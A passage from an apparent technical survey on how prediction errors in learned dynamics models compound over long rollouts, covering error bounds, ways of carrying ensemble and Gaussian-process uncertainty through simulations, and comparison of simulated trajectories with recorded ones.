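With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.05$, the limit is 495, but no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the standard proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share $e$ of its probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead, show that it is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps, and obtain

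$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

which is about 83 in the example. Nobody can improve on this, because a two-state system attains it. In reality the first state pays 1 for ever, and in the model it leaks with probability $e$ per step into a second state that pays nothing. This is the missing-failure example again, with the roles of model and reality exchanged.

Over $n$ steps without discounting, the original limit is $e\,n(n-1)/2$ and the tight one is $n - (1-(1-e)^n)/e$. For $e = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, they are about 500 and 368, out of a possible 1,000. For $e = 0.0001$ they are 50 and 48, so the original limit is only slightly looser when the errors are small. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this growth with the square of the horizon a major issue of model learning. The error in a safety probability grows at most linearly, because a run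 can violate a safety property only once, whereas an early split can add up to one unit of reward error at every remaining step.

Lobel and Parr show that when planning finds the policy that is optimal in the model, that policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the limit, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

### Averaging over the states the real system visits

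The condition "at most $e$ everywhere" is one that no data set can confirm, and the coupling argument doesn't need it. The runs split at step $k+1$ only if they were together until then. They were therefore at a state $X_k$ that the real run visits, and the chance of a split there is $d(X_k)$. Adding up over the steps gives

$$\big|P(\varphi)-\hat P(\varphi)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[d(X_k)\big] \;=\; n\,\bar e ,$$

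where $\bar e$ is the average one-step error over the states that the real closed loop visits during its first $n$ steps. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the corresponding result for rewards, adapted from Ross and Bagnell (2012).

If the model is completely wrong at a state that takes up one step in 2,000, the uniform bound has $e = 1$ and guarantees nothing. The averaged bound has $\bar e = 0.0005$, which over 1,000 steps allows an error of 0.5. That error is still large because a run visits the state 0.5 times on average. Improving the model at that state, or changing the controller so that it goes there less often, would give a better guarantee.

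The expectation also determines which test data are relevant. They should come from the real system, under the policy that the safety claim is about, with the same kinds of starting state and over the same horizon. If the policy visits some combinations of state and action up to $c$ times as often as the data do, the error under the policy can be up to $c$ times the measured error. Talvitie uses a similar ratio to express how well a learning algorithm's exploration covers the states that a good policy would reach. For the tank, the ratio can be infinite, because a controller might heat at 25 degrees and the thermostat's log has no examples of that.

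By symmetry, the bound also holds with the expectation taken over the model's own rollouts. This version is less useful because a rollout may reach states that the real system never enters, where nobody can measure the error.

The averaged bound doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in such states, even though a rollout continues from its own mistakes, because the bound treats everything after a split as lost. Talvitie shows how pessimistic this can be with a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at targets with moving bullseyes. The model gets only the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. The version with the lowest possible one-step error draws a misplaced bullseye, then has to continue from an image unlike any in its training data, and makes further errors. Within a few steps the targets themselves tend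 to vanish, and the rollout is useless for planning. Another model makes the same errors on real images but continues sensibly from its own faulty ones, and it works well. Any bound based on one-step error at real states is the same for both models. Measuring how error grows in trained models therefore requires rollouts, which a later section covers.

### Adding up divergence

Total variation is hard to measure, but log scores are easy to compute. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the true kernel to the model is the expected amount by which the model's log score falls short of the true kernel's:

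$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P(\cdot\mid x,\pi(x))}\left[\ln\frac{p(x'\mid x,\pi(x))}{\hat p(x'\mid x,\pi(x))}\right].$$

The density of a run is a product of one-step densities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between the two distributions over runs is exactly $nk$, where $k$ is the average of $D$ over the states the real system visits. *Pinsker's inequality* says that total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence. Together these give

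$$\big|P(\varphi)-\hat P(\varphi)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{nk/2}.$$

The divergence bound can be much tighter than the coupling bound when the error is small and spread out. Suppose the model's forecast is normal with the right standard deviation, but its mean is off by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Then $e \approx 0.004$ and $k = 0.00005$. Over 100 steps, the coupling bound is 33 percentage points and the divergence bound is 5. For the tank with slightly too little noise in the model, the coupling bound over 20 steps is 27 percentage points and the divergence bound is 10.

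Because of the square root, a strict tolerance requires a very small $k$. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.001 over 1,000 steps, $k$ must be no more than $2\times10^{-9}$. If the model gives zero probability to a failure that can happen, $k$ is infinite and the bound gives no information, even where the coupling bound would be small. Braverman and colleagues use the same inequality for language models. They conclude that a per-word divergence of about one over the length of the text, though small enough for the model to count as accurate, gives no useful control over long-run properties of generated text, and that the bound can't be improved in the worst case.

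$k$ is also hard to determine, because it is the difference between two scores and only one of them is known. For the hot machine $k$ is 0.238, so the bound passes 1 after nine steps, but someone who has only the lazy model can't calculate this. Comparing the lazy model with a better one gives a lower bound on $k$, equal to the gap between their scores, but a safety claim requires evidence that $k$ is small.

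### Ratios for rare events

Neither bound is much use for very small probabilities. If a model puts the risk of an accident at one in a million, an allowance of even 0.001 makes the figure meaningless. A claim about a rare event needs a bound that multiplies. Suppose that for every state $x$ and every set $B$,

$$P(B\mid x,\pi(x)) \le r\,\hat P(B\mid x,\pi(x)).$$

The true density of any run is then at most $r^n$ times the model's, so $P(\varphi) \le r^n\hat P(\varphi)$. With $r = 1.001$ and 1,000 steps, the factor is 2.7, so if the model's risk is one in a million, the true risk is at most 2.7 in a million. The coupling bound alone would allow a risk of up to 63% for the same pair of kernels. *Optimal and instance-dependent guarantees for Markovian linear stochastic approximation* (2021) has a lemma of the same form, in which the logarithm of the largest ratio between two chains grows by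 at most a fixed amount per step.

The condition is strict enough to fail even for the tank. With true noise of 0.62 and modelled noise of 0.60, the ratio of true to modelled density is 1.33 at 1.9 degrees above the mean and rises without limit further out, so no finite $r$ exists. An analyst can set aside the most extreme draws and add their total probability to the answer, but must know that probability. The ratio is also hardest to check for rare transitions, where it matters most, because measuring a transition that happens once in a million steps takes many millions of steps.

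However, $r^n$ is far too high when the model's only error is in the probability of the failure step. In the earlier example, the failure had a probability of one in 100,000 per step and the model's estimate was one in a million, so $r$ is 10. The true risk over 10,000 steps is also about ten times the model's figure, not $10^{10{,}000}$ times, because each run can fail only once.

### Systems with little noise

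Total variation does not depend on how far apart two predictions are. If the tank has no noise and goes to 26.10 degrees when the model predicts 26.11, the two distributions do not overlap. Then $e = 1$ and the coupling fails at the first step, although most people would call this an excellent model.

The *Wasserstein distance* deals with this. It is the smallest average distance between partners that any pairing of draws from the two distributions can achieve. Here it is 0.01 degrees. *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz, 2024) points out that total variation is the special case in which any two different states are a distance of 1 apart.

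Suppose the Wasserstein error of each one-step prediction is at most $w$, and that two states a certain distance apart lead to next-state distributions at most $L$ times as far apart. The number $L$ is called a *Lipschitz constant*. At each step, the dynamics stretch the existing gap between the real run and the model's run by at most a factor of $L$, and the model adds a new error of at most $w$. The expected gap after $n$ steps is therefore at most

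$$w\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) \;=\; w\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1},$$

or $nw$ if $L = 1$. With $w = 0.01$ degrees and 100 steps, small differences in $L$ matter a great deal:

| $L$ | Growth factor | Largest expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19.9 | 0.2 degrees |
| 1 | 100 | 1 degree |
| 1.05 | 2,610 | 26 degrees |

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound of this kind for a fixed sequence of actions. With fixed actions, the tank has $L = 0.6$ when the heater is off and 0.1 when it is on, so errors shrink quickly. But when the thermostat chooses the actions, a tank at 19.99 degrees heats up to about 26.6 and one at 20.01 cools to about 11.6, so a gap of 0.02 degrees grows to 15. Any controller that switches abruptly can amplify errors this way, as can a collision or a sticking valve.

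A bound on distance also has to be turned into a bound on probability, because even a small gap can change whether a run is safe. If the limit is 28 degrees, for example, the rollout may peak at 27.99 while the real system reaches 28.01. The usual solution is to require a margin. If the system and the model are both deterministic, the gap can never exceed the figure in the table, so with $L = 0.95$ it is enough to check that the rollout stays at least 0.2 degrees below the limit. With noise, the formula limits only the average gap. If that average is 0.02 degrees, the chance of a gap of more than 1 degree at a given moment is at most 2%. Over a run of 100 steps, these bounds can add up to more than 1, in which case they guarantee nothing about the run as a whole.

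### The state at one time and the whole path

This last problem reflects a general difference between claims about the state at a given step and claims about a whole trajectory. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.0001 per step, and a technician repairs it with probability one half at each step after that. A model predicts repairs correctly but leaves out breakdowns. At any late step, the real machine is broken with probability 0.0002, and the model gives this a probability of 0. That error never gets larger, however long the machine runs. But the probability that the machine has broken down at least once within 100,000 steps is 99.995%, and the model gives this a probability of 0 too.

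Many systems forget. If two copies start in different states, their distributions come together again, with the distance between them shrinking by at least a share $\alpha$ at each step. Old errors then fade while new ones come in, and Rudolf and colleagues prove that for two chains with the same start, the error in the distribution *at* step $n$ is at most

$$e\,\min(n,\,1/\alpha).$$

For the machine, $\alpha$ is about one half, so the bound gives 0.0002, which is the correct value. *Optimal approximating Markov chains for Bayesian inference* (2015) gives an example of a two-state chain whose long-run error is exactly $e/\alpha$, so this bound can't be improved in general either.

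Whether a system has ever broken down depends on its whole path. As with the counter for streaks, an analyst can make this a property of a single state by adding a memory bit that switches on at the first breakdown and stays on. Two copies of the enlarged system with different bits may stay different forever, so $\alpha = 0$ and the bound goes back to $ne$.

So a tiny error that has stopped growing at long lead times is no evidence that the model is right about failures along the way. A system's forgetting of its earlier states makes it easier to predict whether a requirement is met at a single time, such as "the temperature at 6 a.m. must be between 15 and 27", but not whether one is met throughout the night, such as "never above 28 all night".

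### When the horizon has no end

As $n$ grows, $1-(1-e)^n$ tends to 1 for any $e$ above zero. If the model gives failure a probability of 0 at each step and the true probability is $e$, then the probability of eventually failing is 0 in the model and 1 in reality, even if $e$ is one in a billion. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states, each within $e$ of the others, from which the probabilities of eventually reaching a goal are 0, one half and 1.

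They also discuss a remedy, which comes from earlier work by Haesaert and co-authors in control theory. The trouble arises when one model treats an outcome as impossible and the other treats it as merely unlikely. So give a separate label to the states from which the goal can no longer be reached, and require the two models to agree on labels. Let $N$ be the number of steps until the run reaches either the goal or one of those hopeless states. The error in the probability of ever reaching the goal is then at most

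$$e\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

The coupling explains why, since the two runs only have to stay together until the outcome is decided, and on average they have $\mathbb{E}[N]$ chances to split before then. Spork and colleagues show with an example that the bound is tight. The bound applies to any requirement that a finite automaton can confirm after finitely many steps.

For a task that ends, such as a vehicle's trip that averages 500 steps and finishes in arrival or a crash, this bound is as tight as the one for a fixed horizon of 500 steps and needs no cut-off. For a plant that runs until it fails, $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is the expected time to failure. If the hazard is about as large as $e$, the bound is about 1 and therefore uninformative.

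We can conclude more if the error is small relative to each transition probability. *Approximating a sequence of observations by a simple process* summarises results by Solan and Vieille (2003) for chains with finitely many states. If the relative probabilities of the transitions that occur reasonably often are close enough, the long-run share of time spent in each state is close too, as are the average length of a visit to a set of states and the time taken to leave it. For example, hazards of 1.0 and 1.1 in 10,000 per step both make eventual failure certain, but give expected lifetimes of 10,000 and about 9,100 steps. An engineer with a relative bound on the hazard can therefore make a useful claim about the time to failure, even though they can't use the model to rule out eventual failure.

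## Carrying model uncertainty through a rollout

The error bounds above compare the real system with one chosen model. In practice, many models fit the data about equally well, and a careful builder keeps a distribution over them. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which model is right, and the right model stays the same throughout a run. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the system itself, such as the tank's noise, which is drawn afresh at every step. The difference hardly matters for a single prediction, because the two variances add, but it can completely change the result of a long rollout. Anyone who writes a simulator therefore has to decide whether to draw the unknown part of the model again at each step or draw it once and keep it for the whole run.

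### Drawing the unknown part once or at every step

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, show the difference with a very simple system:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + c + w_k .$$

Here $w_k$ is noise redrawn at each step and $c$ is an unknown constant, both with mean 0 and variance 1. From a known start, the next state has variance 2 however the simulator treats $c$, so the two simulators make identical one-step forecasts.

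If the simulator redraws $c$ at every step, $c$ acts as extra noise. Positive and negative draws partly cancel, the effect of each draw shrinks by 5% per step, and the variance of the state settles at $2/(1-0.95^2) \approx 20.5$. If the simulator keeps $c$, it pushes the state in the same direction at every step. These pushes add up to $c\,(1+0.95+0.95^2+\dots) = 20c$, which has a variance of 400, and the noise adds another 10.3. For a state that starts at zero, the table shows how the standard deviation grows in each case and the chance that the state is more than 15 from zero.

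| Step | Standard deviation, $c$ redrawn | Standard deviation, $c$ kept | Beyond 15, $c$ redrawn | Beyond 15, $c$ kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0.004% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 18.7 | 0.09% | 42% |
| Long run | 4.5 | 20.3 | 0.1% | 46% |

The 46% mostly reflects uncertainty about $c$. If $c$ is 1, the state is beyond 15 about 94% of the time in the long run, and if $c$ is 0, about three times in a million. Running more simulations won't reduce this uncertainty, but measuring $c$ will. After 100 recorded transitions, the standard deviation of $c$ is about 0.1, and $c$ adds only 1% to the variance of a one-step forecast. Even then, whether the simulator redraws $c$ or keeps it matters for rare events. The chance of being beyond 15 at a late step is about 3 in a million if it redraws $c$ and about 70 in a million if it keeps it.

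Hewing and colleagues also consider an unknown multiplier in place of the unknown constant. Suppose the multiplier has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05. If the simulator redraws it at every step, the state's standard deviation settles at about 3.2. If the simulator keeps one draw for the whole run, the multiplier is above 1 in 16% of runs, and in those runs the state grows without limit.

Redrawing can also make the estimated risk too high. Suppose one machine in ten has a hidden fault that makes it fail with probability 0.01 per step, and the others never fail. A simulator that redraws the machine's type at each step gives a failure probability of 0.001 per step, or 63% over 1,000 steps. The right answer is 10%, because a machine without the fault never develops it. When the unknown is a constant failure rate, redrawing it at each step never gives a lower risk than keeping one draw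 for the whole rollout, and usually gives a higher one. Because redrawing can bias the estimate in either direction, a standard safety margin cannot correct for it.

Redrawing is right for quantities that change from step to step, such as gusts of wind. Some quantities are in between, such as the scale building up on the tank's heating element, and the natural approach is to make them part of the state and let them drift slowly.

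### Drawing a whole function

Usually the unknown part is a function of the state, not a single constant. A *Gaussian process* is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its mean function $\mu(x)$ gives the best guess at each input, and its covariance function $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. If the covariance falls off slowly with distance, the uncertain part is nearly the same at all the states a run visits, much like a constant drawn once and kept for the whole run. If it falls off very quickly, neighbouring states have almost unrelated values, much like a constant redrawn at every step. How much the uncertain part should persist between steps therefore depends on how smooth the function is and how far apart the visited states are.

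Many established methods treat the function's value at each step as independent of its values at earlier steps. Hewing and colleagues describe this as keeping the variance at each step in the run's covariance matrix but setting the covariance between steps to zero. They warn that this underestimates the uncertainty and could lead to failures in safety-critical applications.

The exact method is to let each rollout condition on its own past:

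1. Draw $x_1$ from the prediction at $x_0$.
2. Add the pair $(x_0, x_1)$ to the data, as if it were a real observation, and update the Gaussian process.
3. Draw $x_2$ from the updated prediction at $x_1$, and continue in the same way.

In the example with the unknown constant, suppose the first step lands 2 above $0.95x_0$. Half of that is probably noise and half $c$, so the updated distribution for $c$ has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The next state then has mean $0.95x_1 + 1$ and variance 1.5. A simulator that redraws $c$ would instead use mean $0.95x_1$ and variance 2. Each rollout starts from the real data, so simulated observations from one rollout never affect another.

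The computation this method requires grows with the cube of the horizon, so a run of 1,000 steps takes about a thousand times as much as one of 100. A faster alternative is to approximate the function as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, draw the weights once, and simulate with the resulting function. The computation then grows only in proportion to the horizon. In tests with 20,000 simulated runs, Hewing and colleagues got almost the same results from ten basis functions as from the exact method, though they expect complex systems to need hundreds or thousands. They also derive a formula that keeps the covariance between steps but linearizes the dynamics around the mean path. It was almost perfect for the unknown constant but made large errors for the unknown multiplier. Near zero, an unknown multiplier has almost no effect, so a formula based only on the mean path doesn't account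 for runs that have moved away from zero and are still growing.

### Ensembles

Neural world models usually represent epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Where the models disagree, the data presumably didn't determine the answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS, which simulates many runs in parallel and draws each run's next state from one member's prediction. They called this *trajectory sampling* and described two versions. TS1 picks a random member for each run at every step, while TS∞ uses the same member throughout a run. TS∞ reflects their view that the true dynamics do not change.

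TS∞ also lets us separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The average variance among runs that share a member is aleatoric, and the variance between the members' average runs is epistemic. With a large ensemble for the unknown constant, the aleatoric variance would be about 10 in the long run and the epistemic variance about 400. Collecting more data would help, because very little of the spread comes from noise.

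Many later algorithms, including the widely used MBPO, pick a new ensemble member at every step of the rollout, as Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) went back to one member per rollout in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, trains a controller to do well on average over all the plausible systems and adapt to whichever one it meets, so each simulated run has to come from one consistent system.

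Keeping one ensemble member for a whole rollout limits the number of alternative models to the size of the ensemble. Suppose 1% of the plausible models are dangerous and each member is drawn independently from them all. An ensemble of five then has a 95% chance of containing no dangerous model, and an ensemble of 100 has a 37% chance. Real members are probably less varied than independent draws, which makes the problem worse. NEUBAY uses 100 members, and its average score on 12 simulated walking and running data sets was 80.1. The average fell to 71.6 with 20 members and 65.9 with five. These scores measure how well the controllers performed, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of the probabilities.

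### Moment matching

Another approach, *moment matching*, replaces many simulated runs with a single distribution. After each step, it computes the mean and variance of the predicted state and continues with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. PILCO (2011) did this with Gaussian processes. *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning using deep Gaussian processes* (2020) explains that a normal distribution can't represent a forecast that is skewed or has several peaks, and uses sampled runs instead.

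The thermostat shows how serious this can be, even if the model is exactly right. Suppose the tank's starting temperature has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.6. Half the time the thermostat heats and the next reading is near 26.6; otherwise it is near 11.9. The chance of exceeding 28 degrees is about 0.4%. A normal distribution with the same mean (19.2) and standard deviation (7.4) puts that chance at 12%. Its density is also highest around 19 degrees, a temperature the tank will almost never have at that step.

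### A comparison on simulated systems

Shahid and Fleming measured the calibration of several of these methods over whole rollouts. They used five simulated systems, including a predator–prey model and the chaotic Lorenz equations, at three levels of measurement noise, and averaged three runs of each experiment. They calculated calibration error by summing the squared gaps between nominal and observed coverage for nine prediction intervals, from 10% to 90%. The last column below shows the gap that would produce each average error if the gap were the same at all nine levels.

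| Method | Input to the next step | Average calibration error | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopCast | The point forecast | 0.046 | 7 points |
| Trajectory sampling | A draw from a member's prediction | 0.075 | 9 points |
| Mean propagation | The predicted mean | 0.21 | 15 points |
| Moment matching | A draw from one normal distribution fitted to all members | 0.68 | 27 points |

Moment matching did so badly because its intervals were far too narrow, averaging 3.6 in width compared with 11.5 for trajectory sampling. At every step, it pools the members' predictions and draws new states from the pool, so a run doesn't stay with one member and the members' persistent differences can't build up.

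HopCast, the method Shahid and Fleming propose, estimates uncertainty from past errors instead of propagating it through the rollout. One network makes a point forecast, which becomes its input for the next step. A second network compares the present situation (the starting state, the current state and the step number) with 2,000 stored situations from training rollouts, and draws 1,000 of the errors that the first network made in similar ones. The quantiles of these errors give the interval. The intervals can therefore narrow again when a rollout enters a region where past errors were small.

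HopCast's advantage over trajectory sampling is less consistent than the averages suggest. HopCast had the lower error in 10 of the 15 settings, and trajectory sampling had the lower error in the other five, two of them by a very small margin. Nearly half of HopCast's total error came from one setting, where its error was 0.32. Shahid and Fleming tuned both methods, adjusting HopCast by hand and choosing the number of ensemble members that gave the best calibration. HopCast works only for rollouts that are no longer than those in its training data and use the same time interval.

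HopCast draws its errors separately at each step, which is a bigger limitation for safety claims. It can give a good interval for the temperature at step 300, but it doesn't produce whole trajectories, so it can't give the probability that the temperature exceeds a limit at some point during the run.

### Giving every member the same input

A simple way to run an ensemble is to average the members' predictions at each step and give that average to all of them as the next input. In the example with the unknown constant, each member has its own value of $c$. When they all start each step from the same state, their predictions differ only by the differences in $c$, so the standard deviation of their predictions is 1 at both step 1 and step 500. By step 500, the real system is typically about 20 away from the average. An interval of one standard deviation either side of the average would contain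 the real state only about 4% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal forecast.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a failure of this kind in a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model predicts 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed, 50 times a second. It has five output heads, and its developers subtract the heads' disagreement from the reward when they train a controller, so that the controller avoids states where the model is unreliable. Singh tested the model on the ten 20-second episodes released with it, which give 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. The released evaluation code feeds every head the ensemble mean, and with this method only 4.6% of outcomes in 100-step (two-second) rollouts were within one standard deviation of the forecast. When Singh fed each head its own predictions instead, coverage rose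 to 33%.

Coverage was still far below 68%, for two other reasons. First, the spread is too small even one step ahead, where no error has accumulated, and covers only 16% of outcomes. Second, each head shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the shared network's output. Singh also trained separate models from scratch and tested them on held-out episodes. Ensembles of three independent models, each following its own predictions, reached 48% coverage on 20 trajectories. Ensembles of five heads with a shared network reached 42%.

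No single multiplier corrects the released model's spread at every horizon. To cover 68% of outcomes, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times at 100 steps and 42 times at 368 steps. A multiplier chosen from a one-step test would still leave the intervals almost five times too narrow at 100 steps. Singh therefore fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought one-sigma coverage to within ten points of the target at every horizon. But two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because large errors, which safety claims usually depend on, were more common than in a normal distribution.

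The spread was much better at ranking errors than at measuring their size. Its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 at 100 steps, which is high partly because both grow during any rollout. In a follow-up, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 when the rollout and the step number are held fixed.

The evidence comes from simulator recordings of one robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so it may have been trained on the test episodes. For Singh's own models, testing on training data made the long-horizon results look better than they were. Singh also didn't test the rollouts the developers use to train controllers, which follow one ensemble member per simulated robot and so may have a more realistic spread.

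### Too little spread or too much

In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) argue that trajectory sampling makes rollouts spread out too much because it adds uncertainty about the model to the system's own noise. Their version of trajectory sampling redraws the ensemble member at each step, which Hewing and colleagues criticise for giving too little spread.

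Both criticisms are right, because they compare the rollouts with different things. Suppose the unknown constant $c$ is 1. The real system then settles around 20, with a standard deviation of 3.2 from its own noise. A simulator that redraws $c$ settles around 0, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The simulator's spread is wider than the real system's but still far too narrow to cover 20.

Frauenknecht and colleagues want simulated data that look like data from the real system, so that a controller can learn from them. Their method, *Infoprop*, removes the epistemic part. For a state with a single variable, let $m$ be the ensemble's average prediction, $\sigma^2$ the average noise variance the members predict, and $\delta^2$ the variance of the members' mean predictions around $m$. The method first draws a state $\hat s$ by trajectory sampling, which has a variance of about $\sigma^2+\delta^2$.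 It then computes the share of that variance due to real noise and uses it to shrink the draw towards the average:

$$K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\delta^2}, \qquad \tilde s = m + K(\hat s - m) + \sqrt{(1-K)\,\sigma^2}\;u ,$$

where $u$ is a new draw from a standard normal distribution. Shrinking the draw leaves a variance of $K\sigma^2$, and the last term brings it back up to exactly $\sigma^2$. For the unknown constant, $K$ is one half. Rollouts of the average model with only its own noise have a long-run standard deviation of 3.2, as the real system does, and a chance of about 3 in a million of being beyond 15.

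That is a reasonable way to make training data, but using it to estimate risk is dangerous. The method assumes that the ensemble's average is unbiased and that the members don't underestimate the noise. If the average is wrong about $c$, the rollouts are in the wrong place and their spread is too narrow to show it. The second assumption is doubtful for the quadruped model, whose training pushes the predicted variance towards zero. Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the method on a random walk, with 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated runs of 100 steps. The simulated runs followed the real ones closely and were slightly more spread out, while trajectory sampling soon spread out much further. The walk is an easy case because the data cover it well and the ensemble has little bias.

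To estimate a safety probability, the simulator should keep the same plausible model throughout each run, because the real system will be one particular system for the whole run. Removing epistemic noise makes sense when training a controller on data typical of the real system, provided the rollouts stay where the model is accurate. Training a controller to adapt to an unknown system, as in NEUBAY, again requires one model per run.

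### Stopping a rollout when the model becomes unreliable

Infoprop also ends rollouts that have become too uncertain. The formula for $\tilde s$ leaves a variance of $(1-K)\sigma^2$ that the model's draw doesn't explain. Frauenknecht and colleagues convert this variance into the number of bits of information lost at that step about where the real system would be. With states rounded to the nearest 0.1, the loss for the unknown constant $c$ is about 4.9 bits per step, or about 2.0 if 100 transitions have narrowed $c$ down. A rollout ends when a single step loses more information than 99% of the steps in the recorded data, or when the total loss exceeds 100 times the loss of a step at the first percentile.

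The limit on the total is new. Frauenknecht and colleagues' earlier method, MACURA, ended a rollout only when the members disagreed too much at a single step, so a rollout could pass every check while small errors added up. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, MACURA's rollouts normally stop after at most 10 steps, and when the researchers raised the cap to 100, the simulated data became inconsistent with the real data. Infoprop's rollouts stayed consistent for up to 100 steps. On a simulated humanoid, however, learning with Infoprop became unstable, which its developers attribute to the learning algorithm rather than the rollouts.

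Stopping rollouts early can also hurt performance. NEUBAY ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of its values on the recorded data. With the threshold at the maximum, rollouts often lasted between 64 and 512 steps, and the average score on the 12 walking and running data sets was 80.1. The score fell to 45.1 with the threshold at the 99th percentile and to 22.5 at the 90th. Even if a rollout looks like the recorded data, a threshold at the 90th percentile will stop it after about ten steps on average. The controller then has to rely on its own estimate of all later reward, and Ni and colleagues found those estimates were much too high.

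All these rules rely on members disagreeing where they are wrong. In situations the data don't cover, such as heating the tank at 25 degrees, the members may all agree on the same wrong answer. Warning signs that don't use the ensemble may not help either. In the follow-up audit, Singh tested two: whether predicted joint angles were consistent with predicted joint speeds, and how fast small errors were growing. Neither reliably detected when a rollout had become worse than predicting no change. The first did no better than chance, and the second did worse than counting steps.

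A risk estimate also has to account for the rollouts that stopped early. Suppose that out of 1,000 rollouts, 945 finish safely, 5 fail and 50 stop because the model has become too uncertain. Leaving out the 50 gives a risk of about 0.5%, but they stopped in unfamiliar states, where failures may be much more common. Counting them all as failures gives 5.5%. The simulation therefore supports only a range from 0.5% to 5.5%, before allowing for sampling error and for any mistakes that all the members share.

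## Comparing simulated trajectories with recorded ones

The most direct way to test rollouts is to compare them with a recorded run from outside the model's training data. A tester starts the model from the recording's initial state, simulates many rollouts, and checks whether the recording could plausibly be one of them.

### Setting up the comparison

The tester should set aside whole runs before training begins. Splitting the log transition by transition puts steps from the same run in both the training and test sets. The model can then learn features of that run, such as how much scale was on the tank's heating element that day. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained models on 100 simulated trajectories and tested them on another 100.

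The number of independent runs can be much smaller than the total number of runs. One of Lambert and colleagues' data sets has 3,800 steps from a walking robot, which they cut at random into episodes of 50 steps. There are 3,751 possible episodes, but at most 76 that don't overlap. Two episodes that share 49 steps are nearly the same observation, so only non-overlapping episodes can count as independent. Even those aren't independent if an unknown condition lasts longer than an episode. For example, if the amount of scale on the heating element differs from day to day, the number of independent observations is closer to the number of days.

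Each rollout needs the same starting state as its recorded partner. If that state is uncertain, the rollouts should start from a range of plausible states, which affects the comparison. *GenCast* (2023), a weather model from Google DeepMind, starts its forecasts this way, but its developers compare them with a single best estimate of the weather, so they expect the forecasts to look too spread out at short lead times.

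The policy has to match too, and the tester must decide whether to replay the recorded actions or let the controller choose new ones. Lambert and colleagues replay them. In their basic experiment the actions are random, so replaying them is fair. But a real controller responds to what the system does, and then replay can make even a perfect model look bad. Suppose that

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k,$$

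where the noise $w_k$ has variance 1 and the controller cancels the current state by choosing $u_k = -x_k$. The real state is then always a single draw of noise, with standard deviation 1. A rollout has its own noise, which the recorded actions don't cancel, so it wanders off. After 100 steps its standard deviation is about 14, although the model is exactly right.

Replay can also hide errors, because the tank's thermostat can amplify a small error that a fixed heating pattern would shrink. A safety claim about the closed loop therefore requires rollouts in which the policy acts on the model's own states.

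### Comparing paths and comparing distributions

The obvious measure of error is the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. Lambert and colleagues plotted the squared distance at each step for a range of systems. The error soon levelled off in stable linear systems but grew quickly in systems close to instability. Extra noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster. These curves can be used to estimate how far ahead a model can predict a path, but they are a poor guide to the model's probabilities.

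If a quantity changes by an independent shock of variance 1 at each step, two real runs from the same start differ by $2k$ in mean square after $k$ steps, and so do a real run and a rollout of the perfect model. A model that always predicts no change has a mean squared error of only $k$, half that of the perfect model. Similarly, Lambert and colleagues found that always predicting zero in their linear systems gave errors comparable to a neural network's.

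Chaotic systems cause the same problem even without noise. If small differences double at every step, an error of one part in a million in the starting state grows as large as the state itself after 20 steps. Even the true equations couldn't reproduce the recorded path from that start, but they would still give the right distribution of paths. For noisy and chaotic systems, the tester should therefore check whether the recording is typical of the rollouts.

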